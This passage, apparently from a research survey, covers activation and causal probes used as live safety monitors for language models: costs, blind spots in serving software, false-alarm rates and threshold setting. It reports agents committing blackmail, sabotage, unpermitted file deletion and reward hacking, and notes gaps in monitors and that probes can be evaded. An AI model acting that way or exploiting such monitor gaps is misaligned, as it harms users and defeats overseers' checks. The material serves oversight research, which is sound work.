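On Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021) in a new language. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. There was no advantage on either model when the predictors estimated whether the program passed its tests instead of whether the model's verdict was right.

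Changing the type of problem lowered scores more. On Qwen3-Coder, every predictor of verdicts trained on algorithmic puzzles scored below 0.49 on practical tasks that call software libraries, while the model's own confidence scored 0.55. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, against 0.52 for the ordinary probe, but the model's confidence did about as well as the causal methods, at 0.67.

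On Qwen3-Coder, repeated interventions did not measurably improve on value probing, although they had helped considerably in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The choice of directions did matter. Value probing on six hidden-state directions picked by DAS scored 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 on six random directions, so the advantage did not come just from giving the classifier fewer numbers to learn from.

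On gpt-oss, directions that controlled the verdict did not always predict it. In some later layers, swaps produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing on the same directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than on random directions. Anyone who uses DAS to place a monitor therefore has to test the monitor separately on data not used in training.

Campos and colleagues also tested whether the predictors could separate correct from incorrect verdicts on programs written for the same problem. On Qwen3-Coder, all the trained methods had an AUROC of only about 0.62. The causal methods' advantage came mainly from identifying problems where the model's verdicts were unreliable.

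An ordinary probe showed the same weakness even more clearly when predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's programs would pass their tests. It scored 0.891 when applied before the model had written any code, and 0.886 when applied while the model was judging the finished program. The early probe could identify the kind of problem on which the model tends to fail, but it could not distinguish good from bad programs for the same problem (0.514).

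### Can a probe foresee a harmful action?

Recognising a difficult problem is useful for deciding which programs to test. A monitor meant to stop a harmful action before it happens must also predict whether the model will take that action, because the same situation can end harmlessly or badly. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports a negative result on this kind of prediction for each of three model families.

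One test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct used a direction that separates the hidden states of a fine-tuned version of the model from those of the original. The direction distinguished the two versions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but it never triggered when used as an alarm. It stayed below the alarm threshold in all 143 audited contexts taken before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model was given an unsafe opening to a reply and continued it unsafely. A lower threshold might have caught some of these cases, but the perfect AUROC gave no sign that the alarm would miss them all.

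Fomin and colleagues applied probes to the last token of such unsafe openings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to predict what the model would do next. The features revealed the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above the baseline of always guessing the most common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another did no better than the baseline in five of the six combinations.

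The test on Gemma-3-27B-IT used directions for emotions in a scenario where an agent could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their hidden states were indistinguishable until the first difference in the input. No probe could have told the versions apart before that point, because the model computes each hidden state only from the text so far.

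Only the Gemma test also altered the hidden states. Fomin and colleagues steered the model along emotion directions, but the effect looked less specific to emotion when they compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. This comparison is probably stricter than the one with random directions in the amnesic probing experiments, since a random direction may affect the model less than one that represents a real concept. An experimenter who had tried only the emotion directions could have concluded too quickly that emotions were causing the blackmail.

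These results show that a probe may not predict an action even if it scores perfectly on a related comparison or steering with it has an effect. Causal testing could still be useful for monitors, because the tests on Qwen and Llama involved only reading.

Recognising misconduct that has already begun appears to be easier. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), two probe designs separated a Kimi K3 agent's steps at or after the start of sabotage from earlier and honest steps with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The probes read the model's hidden states after a follow-up question about what the agent had done. Such a monitor might limit damage by stopping an agent after its first bad step, but this result does not show that it could prevent that step.

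### Toxicity in more than 20 models

Researchers have collected both correlational and causal evidence on toxic language. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2026) compared the information about toxicity in the hidden states of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models with the toxicity of the text they wrote. The models strongly encoded the toxicity of their input and of their subsequent output, particularly in the lower layers. This correlational evidence is encouraging for monitoring because the information is available early in the forward pass.

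When Waldis and colleagues compared the models with one another, both the correlational and the causal evidence showed that models that encoded the toxicity of the input more strongly wrote less toxic text. A monitor's designer might not expect this. One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise abuse to avoid continuing it.

A feature that affects the output is therefore not necessarily a danger sign. If an operator took a strong internal signal of input toxicity as a warning of a toxic reply, the alarm might go off most often in models that handle abuse well. An ordinary probe trained on the toxicity of the coming reply is less prone to this error, because its labels determine whether a strong signal counts as evidence for or against a toxic reply. The finding compares different models, so it does not establish how the signal within one model varies with its replies across requests.

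Waldis and colleagues found further variation between types of toxicity, such as threats. A single toxicity alarm could combine features that relate to the output in quite different ways, and a causal test of the overall score might average out those differences. A designer would have to test each type separately to detect them.

### When is a live alarm causal?

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off before an AI agent deletes a user's files without permission. It could run the agent many times from the same situation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some runs may end in deletion and others in a request for permission. The probe's score just before the agent deletes the files or asks should be higher in the runs that end in deletion. This comparison removes the advantage a probe gets from recognising a risky situation. Campos and colleagues did the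 same by comparing programs for the same problem.

A higher score in those runs would justify calling the alarm predictive. To call it causal, the company would have to change the property at the layer and token where the probe reads it. Lowering the property in runs that would otherwise end in deletion should make deletion less common, and raising it in the other runs should make deletion more common. Both directions need testing because amplifying a feature can have a large effect even if suppressing it has almost none, as with the toxic vectors.

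The alteration also has to score well on completeness and selectivity. It should have a clearly larger effect than equally large changes along directions for unrelated concepts. An agent with badly disturbed hidden states might stop deleting files only because it can no longer write a working command, so the company should check that it still completes harmless tasks.

Finally, the company would have to repeat both the predictions and the alterations on kinds of work absent from the training data. *From Correlation to Cause* found that the predictions still held after rewording but the alteration had a weaker effect, so passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the other. None of the studies described here completed this sequence of tests for a harmful action. A company could still use an alarm that failed the causal tests if the alarm predicted deletions well enough, but the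 company would have no evidence that suppressing the signal would make the agent safer.

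## Can a causal probe keep pace with a running model?

A causal probe used as an alarm takes no more computation than an ordinary activation probe of the same size, because the causal tests are done before deployment. Repeating those tests on live requests takes far more, because each test requires running the language model again. Altering a hidden state can take less computation than reading it, or as much as dozens of forward passes, depending on the method.

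### Counting the operations

Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion weights and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. For each token, a forward pass performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations. Attention adds more as the text gets longer. A linear probe on one layer needs about 16,000 operations per token, two for each number in the hidden state. Separate probes on all 80 layers would need about 1.3 million, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the operations in the forward pass.

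| Task | Method | Operations per token | Compared with a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Linear probe on one layer | 16,000 | 1 part in 8.5 million |
| Altering | Adding a fixed vector | 8,000 | 1 part in 17 million |
| Altering | 40 gradient steps on a linear probe | About 2 million | 1 part in 70,000 |
| Altering | 30 gradient steps through the upper half of the model | 4.2 trillion | 30 forward passes |
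| Testing | k reruns of the model | k × 140 billion | k forward passes |

The two gradient methods differ so much because PGD takes its 40 steps on the probe alone, whereas HDMI takes its 30 steps through the model itself. The exception is the final layer, where HDMI amounts to adding a fixed vector. Halfway up the model, each HDMI step runs the upper 40 layers forwards and then backwards, which takes about as many operations as a full forward pass. Each step must also wait for the previous one to finish, so extra hardware cannot run them in parallel.

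Measuring the effect of an alteration takes at least one extra run, and comparing it with the effect of altering an unrelated direction takes another. A minimal causal test therefore roughly triples the computation for a live reply.

Counterfactual simulation, which inserts part of a new input's hidden state into runs on other inputs, needs more reruns. According to Huang and colleagues, it takes N × k forward passes, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the number of other inputs. Checking a 20-token answer against ten inputs therefore takes 200 passes, compared with 20 to write the answer. They give an expected 0.5N passes for value probing, which only reads the state, presumably because the classifier can often give its score before the answer is complete.

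A small k keeps the cost down but makes the score coarse. With four inputs, the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If an inserted state produces the predicted answer half the time, and the inputs are chosen at random, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / k)

which is 0.25 for four inputs and 0.05 for a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many reruns.

An operator can save some of this work. The other inputs are known in advance, so the server can store what the model computes for them up to the point of insertion. The reruns don't depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity can process them together. This shortens the wait, but the model still has to carry out most of the operations.

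### What a probe adds in practice

Operation counts predict delay poorly because a graphics processor (GPU) also spends time moving data and starting each calculation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured the delay from the first step of probing, copying one layer's hidden states out of Qwen2.5-7B. With one request at a time, copying added no detectable delay to a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds. With eight at a time, it added 0.067%. These figures exclude the time the probe would then take to read the copied states.

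The copies took up 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. One hidden state of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so copying the states for 1,000 tokens takes 16 megabytes for one layer and 1.3 gigabytes for all 80. A monitor that updates a running score can discard each state as soon as the probe has processed it.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares the speed of complete activation probes with that of the usual alternative, a separate language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe (a guard model). None of the probes was causally tested. They read every token at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, summarise the tokens within each layer, and then combine the layer summaries. The simplest probe takes an average or maximum. The scoring probe learns how much weight to give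 each token and layer, and the largest probe, with 35 million parameters, uses full attention.

They ran 2,000 prompts one at a time and had the model write a single token after each. The table also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful prompts caught; 100 is perfect. All the probes in the table were trained on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, so ToxicChat tests them on unfamiliar data.

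| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak memory | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB | – | – |
| With simple probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| With scoring probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| With attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| With WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB | 88.9 | 70.8 |
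| With Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB | – | – |

The attention probe came within half a point of WildGuard on familiar data, using well under half the total time and a third of the memory. It did slightly better than WildGuard on ToxicChat, although Meyoyan and Del Corro caution that this is indicative and not a controlled comparison, because the training data differed. They add that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm and a guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

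The simple probe made each prompt take 12% longer, although it has only about 3,000 weights and its computations alone should have added a negligible amount of time. The extra time is probably spent collecting and summarising the states of all the layers, which a probe on a single layer would largely avoid.

The test also overstates the share of response time spent checking a prompt, because the model wrote only one token. For a reply of several hundred tokens, the same 3 to 14 milliseconds would be a small part of the total time. The guard models ran before the main model started. An operator could instead run one alongside the main model on separate hardware, which would reduce the delay but not the memory or computation.

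### Spending more only on unclear cases

Most requests are harmless and easy to recognise, so a monitor can give them a quick check and save the larger calculation for the rest. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built an activation probe that does this. They call it a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts as a linear probe on z, the average of the hidden states in a prompt, and can add up to four further terms:

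s = b + w · z + Σ λᵣ (uᵣ · z)² + Σ λ′ᵣ (u′ᵣ · z)³ + …

The second-order term depends on pairs of numbers in the hidden state, the third-order term on triples, and so on. These terms let the probe recognise patterns that a linear probe cannot. For example, if prompts were harmful whenever two numbers had the same sign, neither number would be informative alone, but the sign of their product would always show whether a prompt was harmful.

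To avoid giving every pair of numbers its own weight, the formula builds each term from 64 directions, the vectors uᵣ. In Gemma-3-27B, where each hidden state has 5,376 numbers, this cuts the second-order term from 29 million weights to about 344,000.

Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first and freeze it, then train the second-order term to improve on it and freeze that, and continue up to the fifth order. The classifier therefore works even if it stops at a lower order. When they trained all the terms together for the final output only, the versions that stopped early were unreliable.

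In use, the monitor adds one term at a time and stops once the probability of harm is far enough from 0.5. Suppose it stops when the probability is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. If the linear probe gives a score of 0.4, the probability is 0.60 and the monitor continues. If the second-order term then adds 1.2, the score becomes 1.6 and the probability 0.83, so the monitor flags the prompt without computing the other three terms.

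On WildGuardMix, this cascade often matched the full classifier while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. Across four language models, the full classifier's F1 was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's. The gain was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on requests for private information about individuals rose by almost 10%. Adding terms did not always help, and the tests mainly covered harmful prompts, not harmful replies.

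Skipping the last four terms also saves little computation in absolute terms. All five terms together take about 1.4 million multiplications, once per prompt, while Gemma needs about 27 billion for every token, so the saving is less than a ten-thousandth of the model's work on one token. An operator with a single probe might as well compute all five. Early stopping would matter more for a monitor that ran hundreds of probes or scored every token separately.

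The share of prompts a probe sends to the next stage matters most when that stage is another language model. An 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks every prompt adds about 30% to the computation a 27-billion-parameter model uses to read the prompts. If a probe sends only one prompt in ten to the guard model, the guard model adds about 3%. McKenzie and colleagues proposed this kind of cascade.

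### What serving software changes

Researchers usually run probes in software that makes hidden states easy to inspect, but companies serve models with engines such as vLLM and SGLang. These engines gain speed partly by skipping or fusing steps, and some of these shortcuts interfere with monitoring. *ProbeX*, a public code repository, contains one developer's tests of linear probes on both engines. Nobody appears to have replicated its results, so they are best treated as problems to check for.

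Inference engines can save time with CUDA graphs, which record a long series of GPU operations and replay them without issuing each one again. The standard tool for reading hidden states does not work inside a CUDA graph, so using it means turning the graphs off. In the ProbeX tests, this raised the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang when the server handled one request at a time. Including the step that copies the hidden states in the graph reduced the overhead to about zero. A test whose baseline also ran without CUDA graphs would measure only the copying and miss this slowdown.

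Prefix caching causes a different problem. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes "keys" and "values" for every token, which later tokens use in attention. AWS's *Tutorial* on the technique explains that the server stores these and reuses them when another request begins with the same text, such as a shared system prompt, so it doesn't have to process the shared tokens again. Modular, a company that makes serving software, says in its handbook page *prefix caching* that engines usually enable the feature by default.

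The cache holds keys and values but not the hidden states that a probe reads. Suppose a 50-token request follows a 1,000-token system prompt that is already in the cache. The model computes new hidden states for only the last 50 tokens, so a probe trained on the average of all 1,050 would receive a quite different average.

Even when the whole prompt is cached, the engine recomputes the last token. Probes on that token were therefore unaffected in the ProbeX tests, but monitors of earlier tokens were "94.4% blind" on requests with a shared beginning. Forcing the engine to recompute everything restored the missing states but cut the number of requests it could handle by a factor of about 2.2.

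Probes that keep running totals may allow a solution that needs less computation. Later text does not change the totals for a shared prefix, so a server could store them with the cached keys and values and continue from there. It would have to recompute the prefix only when the operator installed a new probe.

Caching complicates live causal tests too. If an experimenter wants to alter a token that is already cached, the engine may skip the computation where the alteration should happen. If the alteration does happen, it changes that token's keys and values in higher layers, as well as those of later tokens. The engine must not reuse these for ordinary requests, or one user's test could affect another user's reply.

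Companies also save memory through quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Most of the common methods in the ProbeX tests left the probes intact. The exception was crude rounding to four bits, which lowered the AUROC of a privacy probe by 0.23. A check that compares the probe's direction with a freshly estimated one caught every such failure and raised no false alarms, but the developer validated it on the same tests that had given them the idea for it.

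### The same request, a different verdict

A server does not always compute the same hidden states for the same text, even with the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. The batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together, affects this order and therefore the hidden states.

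In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether such differences change a probe's verdicts. The study used 768 activation probes for film-review sentiment and spam on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained each probe on hidden states from one configuration and tested it on others. The configurations varied in batch size (4, 8 or 16) and number format (float32, or the less precise float16 and bfloat16, which use half as many bits).

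Khatri also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs for a subset of the probes, making 488,070 comparisons at each position in the text. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference in the text came from rounding, not random sampling.

| Token the probe read | Verdicts that changed | Where both runs wrote the same tokens | Where the tokens differed | Change in accuracy |
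|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

About 370 verdicts changed at the prompt and 13,484 at the 20th generated token. Accuracy barely moved, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of these changes. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts went from negative to positive and 6,813 went the other way, which nearly cancelled out their effect on accuracy.

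The probes themselves were stable. Most changes in their verdicts occurred because rounding had led the model to write different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the model's first token in 2.1% of cases but the probe's verdict on the prompt in only 0.14%. By the 20th token, the two runs were producing different tokens in 25% of cases. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

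Gemma-3-4B failed altogether in float16. Some of its hidden states contained numbers too large for the format, and 80% of the stored data was unusable. A monitor needs to detect and report this kind of failure instead of treating a missing score as a harmless one.

These rates may understate the problem for a safety monitor. Khatri used two easy tasks and small batches, and expects probes to be more sensitive on harder tasks with strict alarm thresholds, where more cases lie close to the threshold. To reproduce an alarm, an investigator should run the model over the saved text, because regenerating the reply may produce a different one.

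Rounding is a more serious complication for a causal test. The experimenter attributes a change in the output to the alteration, but a quarter of the bfloat16 runs differed by the 20th token with no alteration. If the original reply came from a batch of 16 and the altered one from a batch of 4, the batch size alone might explain the difference. The experimenter should therefore rerun the unaltered input under the same conditions as the altered one, or use software whose results do not depend on batch size.

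### A fast score can still be late

A probe that scores a token within a fraction of a millisecond can still warn too late, because the evidence may not exist when the probe runs. Gao therefore treats when the monitor reads the score, relative to the action, as part of any claim about a monitor. A probe on the prompt can stop a reply before the user sees any of it, but only if the prompt reveals the problem. If a reply turns harmful after 300 harmless tokens, the user receives those 300 before the probe can read the first harmful one.

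The rule for combining scores can add a longer delay than computing them does. Suppose the first 300 tokens of a reply are harmless and score −1 each, the harmful tokens that follow score 2 each, and the alarm goes off when the average rises above 0. An average over the whole reply stays at or below 0 for the first 150 harmful tokens, which is three seconds of harmful text at 50 tokens per second. An average over the latest ten tokens rises above 0 after four harmful tokens, or less than a tenth of a second, but a few misleading words can also set off the alarm.

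The server could hold back the latest part of a reply until the probe has scored what follows. Holding back 150 tokens would cover the slower average in this example, but every reply would then start three seconds late.

When an agent uses tools, its commands have no effect until it finishes writing them and the software runs them, so a monitor can check each whole command before it runs. There may even be time for a causal test. Gao measured 26 milliseconds per forward pass for Qwen2.5-7B, and at that speed regenerating a 20-token command once takes about half a second. Ten altered versions would take about five seconds in sequence, and perhaps not much more than half a second if the server ran them together.

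The software would have to collect these altered commands without running them, or the test could delete the files it was meant to protect. Five seconds is too long to add to every step of a long task, but it may be acceptable before an action that the user cannot undo. An ordinary probe could flag which of those actions are suspicious enough to test.

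## How many problems do probes catch, and how often are they wrong?

Probes for high-stakes conversations, harmful replies and refusals catch roughly 40% to 80% of cases when the false-positive rate is limited to between 1% and 10%. One probe on an agent under attack caught only 5%. All of these are ordinary activation probes.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations using made-up messages written by GPT-4o, then tested it on 6,461 conversations and documents from six other collections. These included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, requests that required software tools, and attempts to get harmful replies from a chatbot. GPT-4o also labelled the test items, and half of each collection was high-stakes.

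The probe read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on invented messages like those in its training data and averaged about 0.916 on the six collections. Probes on two smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that only counted words did much worse.

McKenzie and colleagues mainly compared the probe with language models that classified the same text. They prompted six Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned four of the smaller ones. The probe had a higher average AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models and was comparable to those with 8 to 12 billion. The best baseline was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to judge the stakes. The paper reports this baseline's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so it is unclear how far behind the probe was.

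At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm at that stage only adds some computation.

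Individual words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". It also raised false alarms on short posts with little context, such as "What's the schedule?". Many of its misses were in the software-tool collection, where the stakes could depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most people but high-stakes for a firm that trades on the answer.

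Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will be used helps considerably. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from a test collection's development data improved the probe, and with more, it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. But McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the comparison does not show that probes benefit more from them than those models would.

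McKenzie and colleagues did not alter Llama's hidden states to test whether the model uses the feature that the probe reads.

### Harmful replies after harmless-looking reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs of a harmful reply, but the text and the reply don't always match. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one mismatch, a model planned to suggest only harmless prank calls, but its reply proposed faking an emergency. The guard model WildGuard classified both the reasoning and the reply, so some mismatches may be classification errors.

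They trained probes to predict from the request and the reasoning whether the reply would be harmful. The probes have 46 million to 86 million parameters, many more than linear probes. At each of 12 to 14 layers, a small neural network converts every token's hidden state into 256 numbers. The probe keeps the highest value each number has reached so far and combines these maxima into a probability of harm, which it updates at every token.

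The probability can fall even though the maxima never do, because some of the weights are negative. Suppose two numbers have weights 1 and −1. If the first token gives (1, 0), the score is 1. If the second gives (0, 3), the maxima become (1, 3) and the score drops to −2.

The table shows the AUROC for predicting harmful replies on WildGuardMix's test set. Three language models read the reasoning as judges, and the table gives the best result for each model under study. In every column but the last, the probes were trained on existing conversations pasted into a fixed template, with their original labels.

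| Model under study | Best judge | Probe on last token | Probe with running maximum | Running maximum, trained on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-R1-Distill | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
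| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The probes with a running maximum outperformed the judges on every model, but the comparison favored the probes because they had been trained for the task and received the user's request as well as the reasoning, while the judges received only the reasoning. Averaging over tokens worked about as well as the running maximum. A probe that read one token at a time was unsuitable for live use because its probability changed by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next.

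Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested whether changes in the probability over time contain more information than its final value. They summarised each sequence of probabilities, which they call a trajectory, with measurements such as its average, its slope and the ratio of its last value to its peak. A second classifier then predicted harm from these measurements.

Of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, 34 had an AUROC below 0.70 when only the final value was used. In those 34, the trajectory classifier improved AUROC by an average of 0.217. On the Aegis dataset, for example, the final value for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.31, much worse than guessing, while a trajectory classifier trained on WildGuardMix scored 0.80.

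Some of this gain may come from the second classifier's better labels rather than from the trajectories. That classifier learned from records of what each model had done, whereas the probe had learned only from the templates. On WildGuardMix, the trajectory classifiers averaged 0.964 across the seven models, while a probe trained on the models' own replies averaged 0.960 without any trajectory measurements.

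A monitor of hidden states is most useful when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, because someone reading the reasoning would miss the problem. At a false-positive rate of 5%, both the trajectory classifier and the final value caught about 40% of these cases. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant.

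Predicting wrong answers to mathematics problems was harder. The final value scored 0.66 to 0.76 on competition problems and 0.31 to 0.76 on school-level ones. The trajectory classifiers came close to their best results after only 5% of the reasoning, so they may have been recognising difficult problems instead of detecting errors. The code probe that predicted failures before the model had written any code had the same limitation. But predictions of harmful replies improved as the reasoning went on, so an early alarm would be less accurate.

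Chrabąszcz and colleagues report no test of whether altering the hidden states would change the replies.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports on activation probes for this behaviour. It studied three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

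These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. They also include reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that a task is an evaluation, but a model could do both and still solve the task honestly.

Goodfire found the signal by comparing simple synthetic code examples with and without the behaviour. It took the direction between the two groups' average hidden states, which is the kind of direction that Mean Projection removes.

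To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but hid information in the maps to make the photographs easier to reconstruct. Neither passage resembles a coding exercise, which makes it less likely that the direction represents only the style of the training examples.

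Goodfire says that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the chain of thought, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. Its summary gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate, so it does not show how many runs without reward hacking an operator would interrupt.

The summary also doesn't mention any test in which Goodfire changed the signal inside a model. Goodfire proposes using the alarms to pause training runs and to find tasks that encourage cheating.

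### Why AUROC does not settle usefulness

AUROC compares harmful and harmless cases in pairs, so it is unaffected by how common harm is. The number of false alarms, however, depends mostly on the number of harmless cases. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 5%:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
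- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

The monitor raises 50,085 alarms, of which 90, or about one in 557, are correct. At one minute per alarm, a person would need 835 hours to check them all.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right, even though its detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC would not change. The share of correct alarms on a balanced test, like the one for high-stakes conversations, is therefore a poor estimate of the share in live use.

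The calculation gives the opposite result for Goodfire's benchmarks. If 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time. The difficult part on these benchmarks is recognising the few runs without reward hacking.

A monitor that caught 90 harmful sessions in the million could raise only 90 false alarms for half of its alarms to be right. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, so a 5% rate would be more than 500 times too high. The best high-stakes probe, which detects 43% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, would raise 43 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

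A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews all 50,085 flagged sessions, recognises 90% of the harmful ones and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one in seven is correct. Checking them all would take less than ten hours.

This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model often worked better than either alone, so the monitors' mistakes differ to some extent. But a misleading phrase could cause both to make errors.

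How rare harm is also affects which sessions to send for the second check. McKenzie and colleagues sent those with scores closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain. On their balanced data, sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as having that model check them all. In a service where one session in 10,000 is harmful, the sessions around the median are almost all harmless, so an operator would do better to send the highest-scoring ones. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend their rule for deployment.

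AUROC also leaves out where a probe makes its mistakes. Imagine two probes that both have an AUROC of 0.90:

- The first scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10% below every harmless case. It can catch 90% with no false alarms.
- The second scores every harmful case above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. It catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 10%.

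Only the first would be useful to an operator who could tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%. A test should therefore report the detection rate at the false-positive rate the operator intends to use.

### Setting the threshold

The false-positive rate depends only on harmless cases, so an operator can set the threshold without any harmful ones. The simplest method is to run the probe on harmless sessions that were not used in training and set the threshold at their highest score, so that only higher scores trigger the alarm.

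None of those sessions triggers the alarm, but this does not mean the false-positive rate is zero, because a new harmless session may score higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in m independent sessions is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Independent harmless examples, no false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
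|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

An operator who sees no false alarms in 59 harmless examples can therefore support a limit of 5% on the false alarm rate, while 23 examples support a limit of about 12%. To support the 0.009% rate in the example of a million sessions, the operator would need about 33,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

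With more examples than the minimum, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more harmful cases. Under Gao's general rule, if the threshold is the r-th highest of m harmless scores, the upper bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. With 100 examples, the operator can use the second-highest score for a 5% limit (the bound is 4.7%) or the fifth-highest for a 10% limit (the bound is 8.9%).

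The examples have to be independent. A hundred readings from one long session may say little about other sessions. The number of readings also affects how often a session triggers an alarm. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for ten readings and 64% for 20. Real readings are usually related. For ten, the chance could be as low as 5%, if the same sessions trigger the alarm every time, or as high as 50%, if no two false alarms fall in the same session. Gao therefore treats each task as one example and uses its highest score. An operator who set the threshold on individual readings could exceed the limit many times over.

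The bound also assumes that future sessions resemble the examples. A new product feature or group of users can make it invalid. Even a valid bound applies only on average, so one kind of customer might receive most of the false alarms. The bound does not indicate how many harmful cases the monitor will catch, and people can sometimes evade probes deliberately.

### What happened when thresholds had to hold

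Gao applied these limits to ordinary activation probes on four prediction tasks without changing the features the probes read. Gao also measured the delay from copying hidden states.

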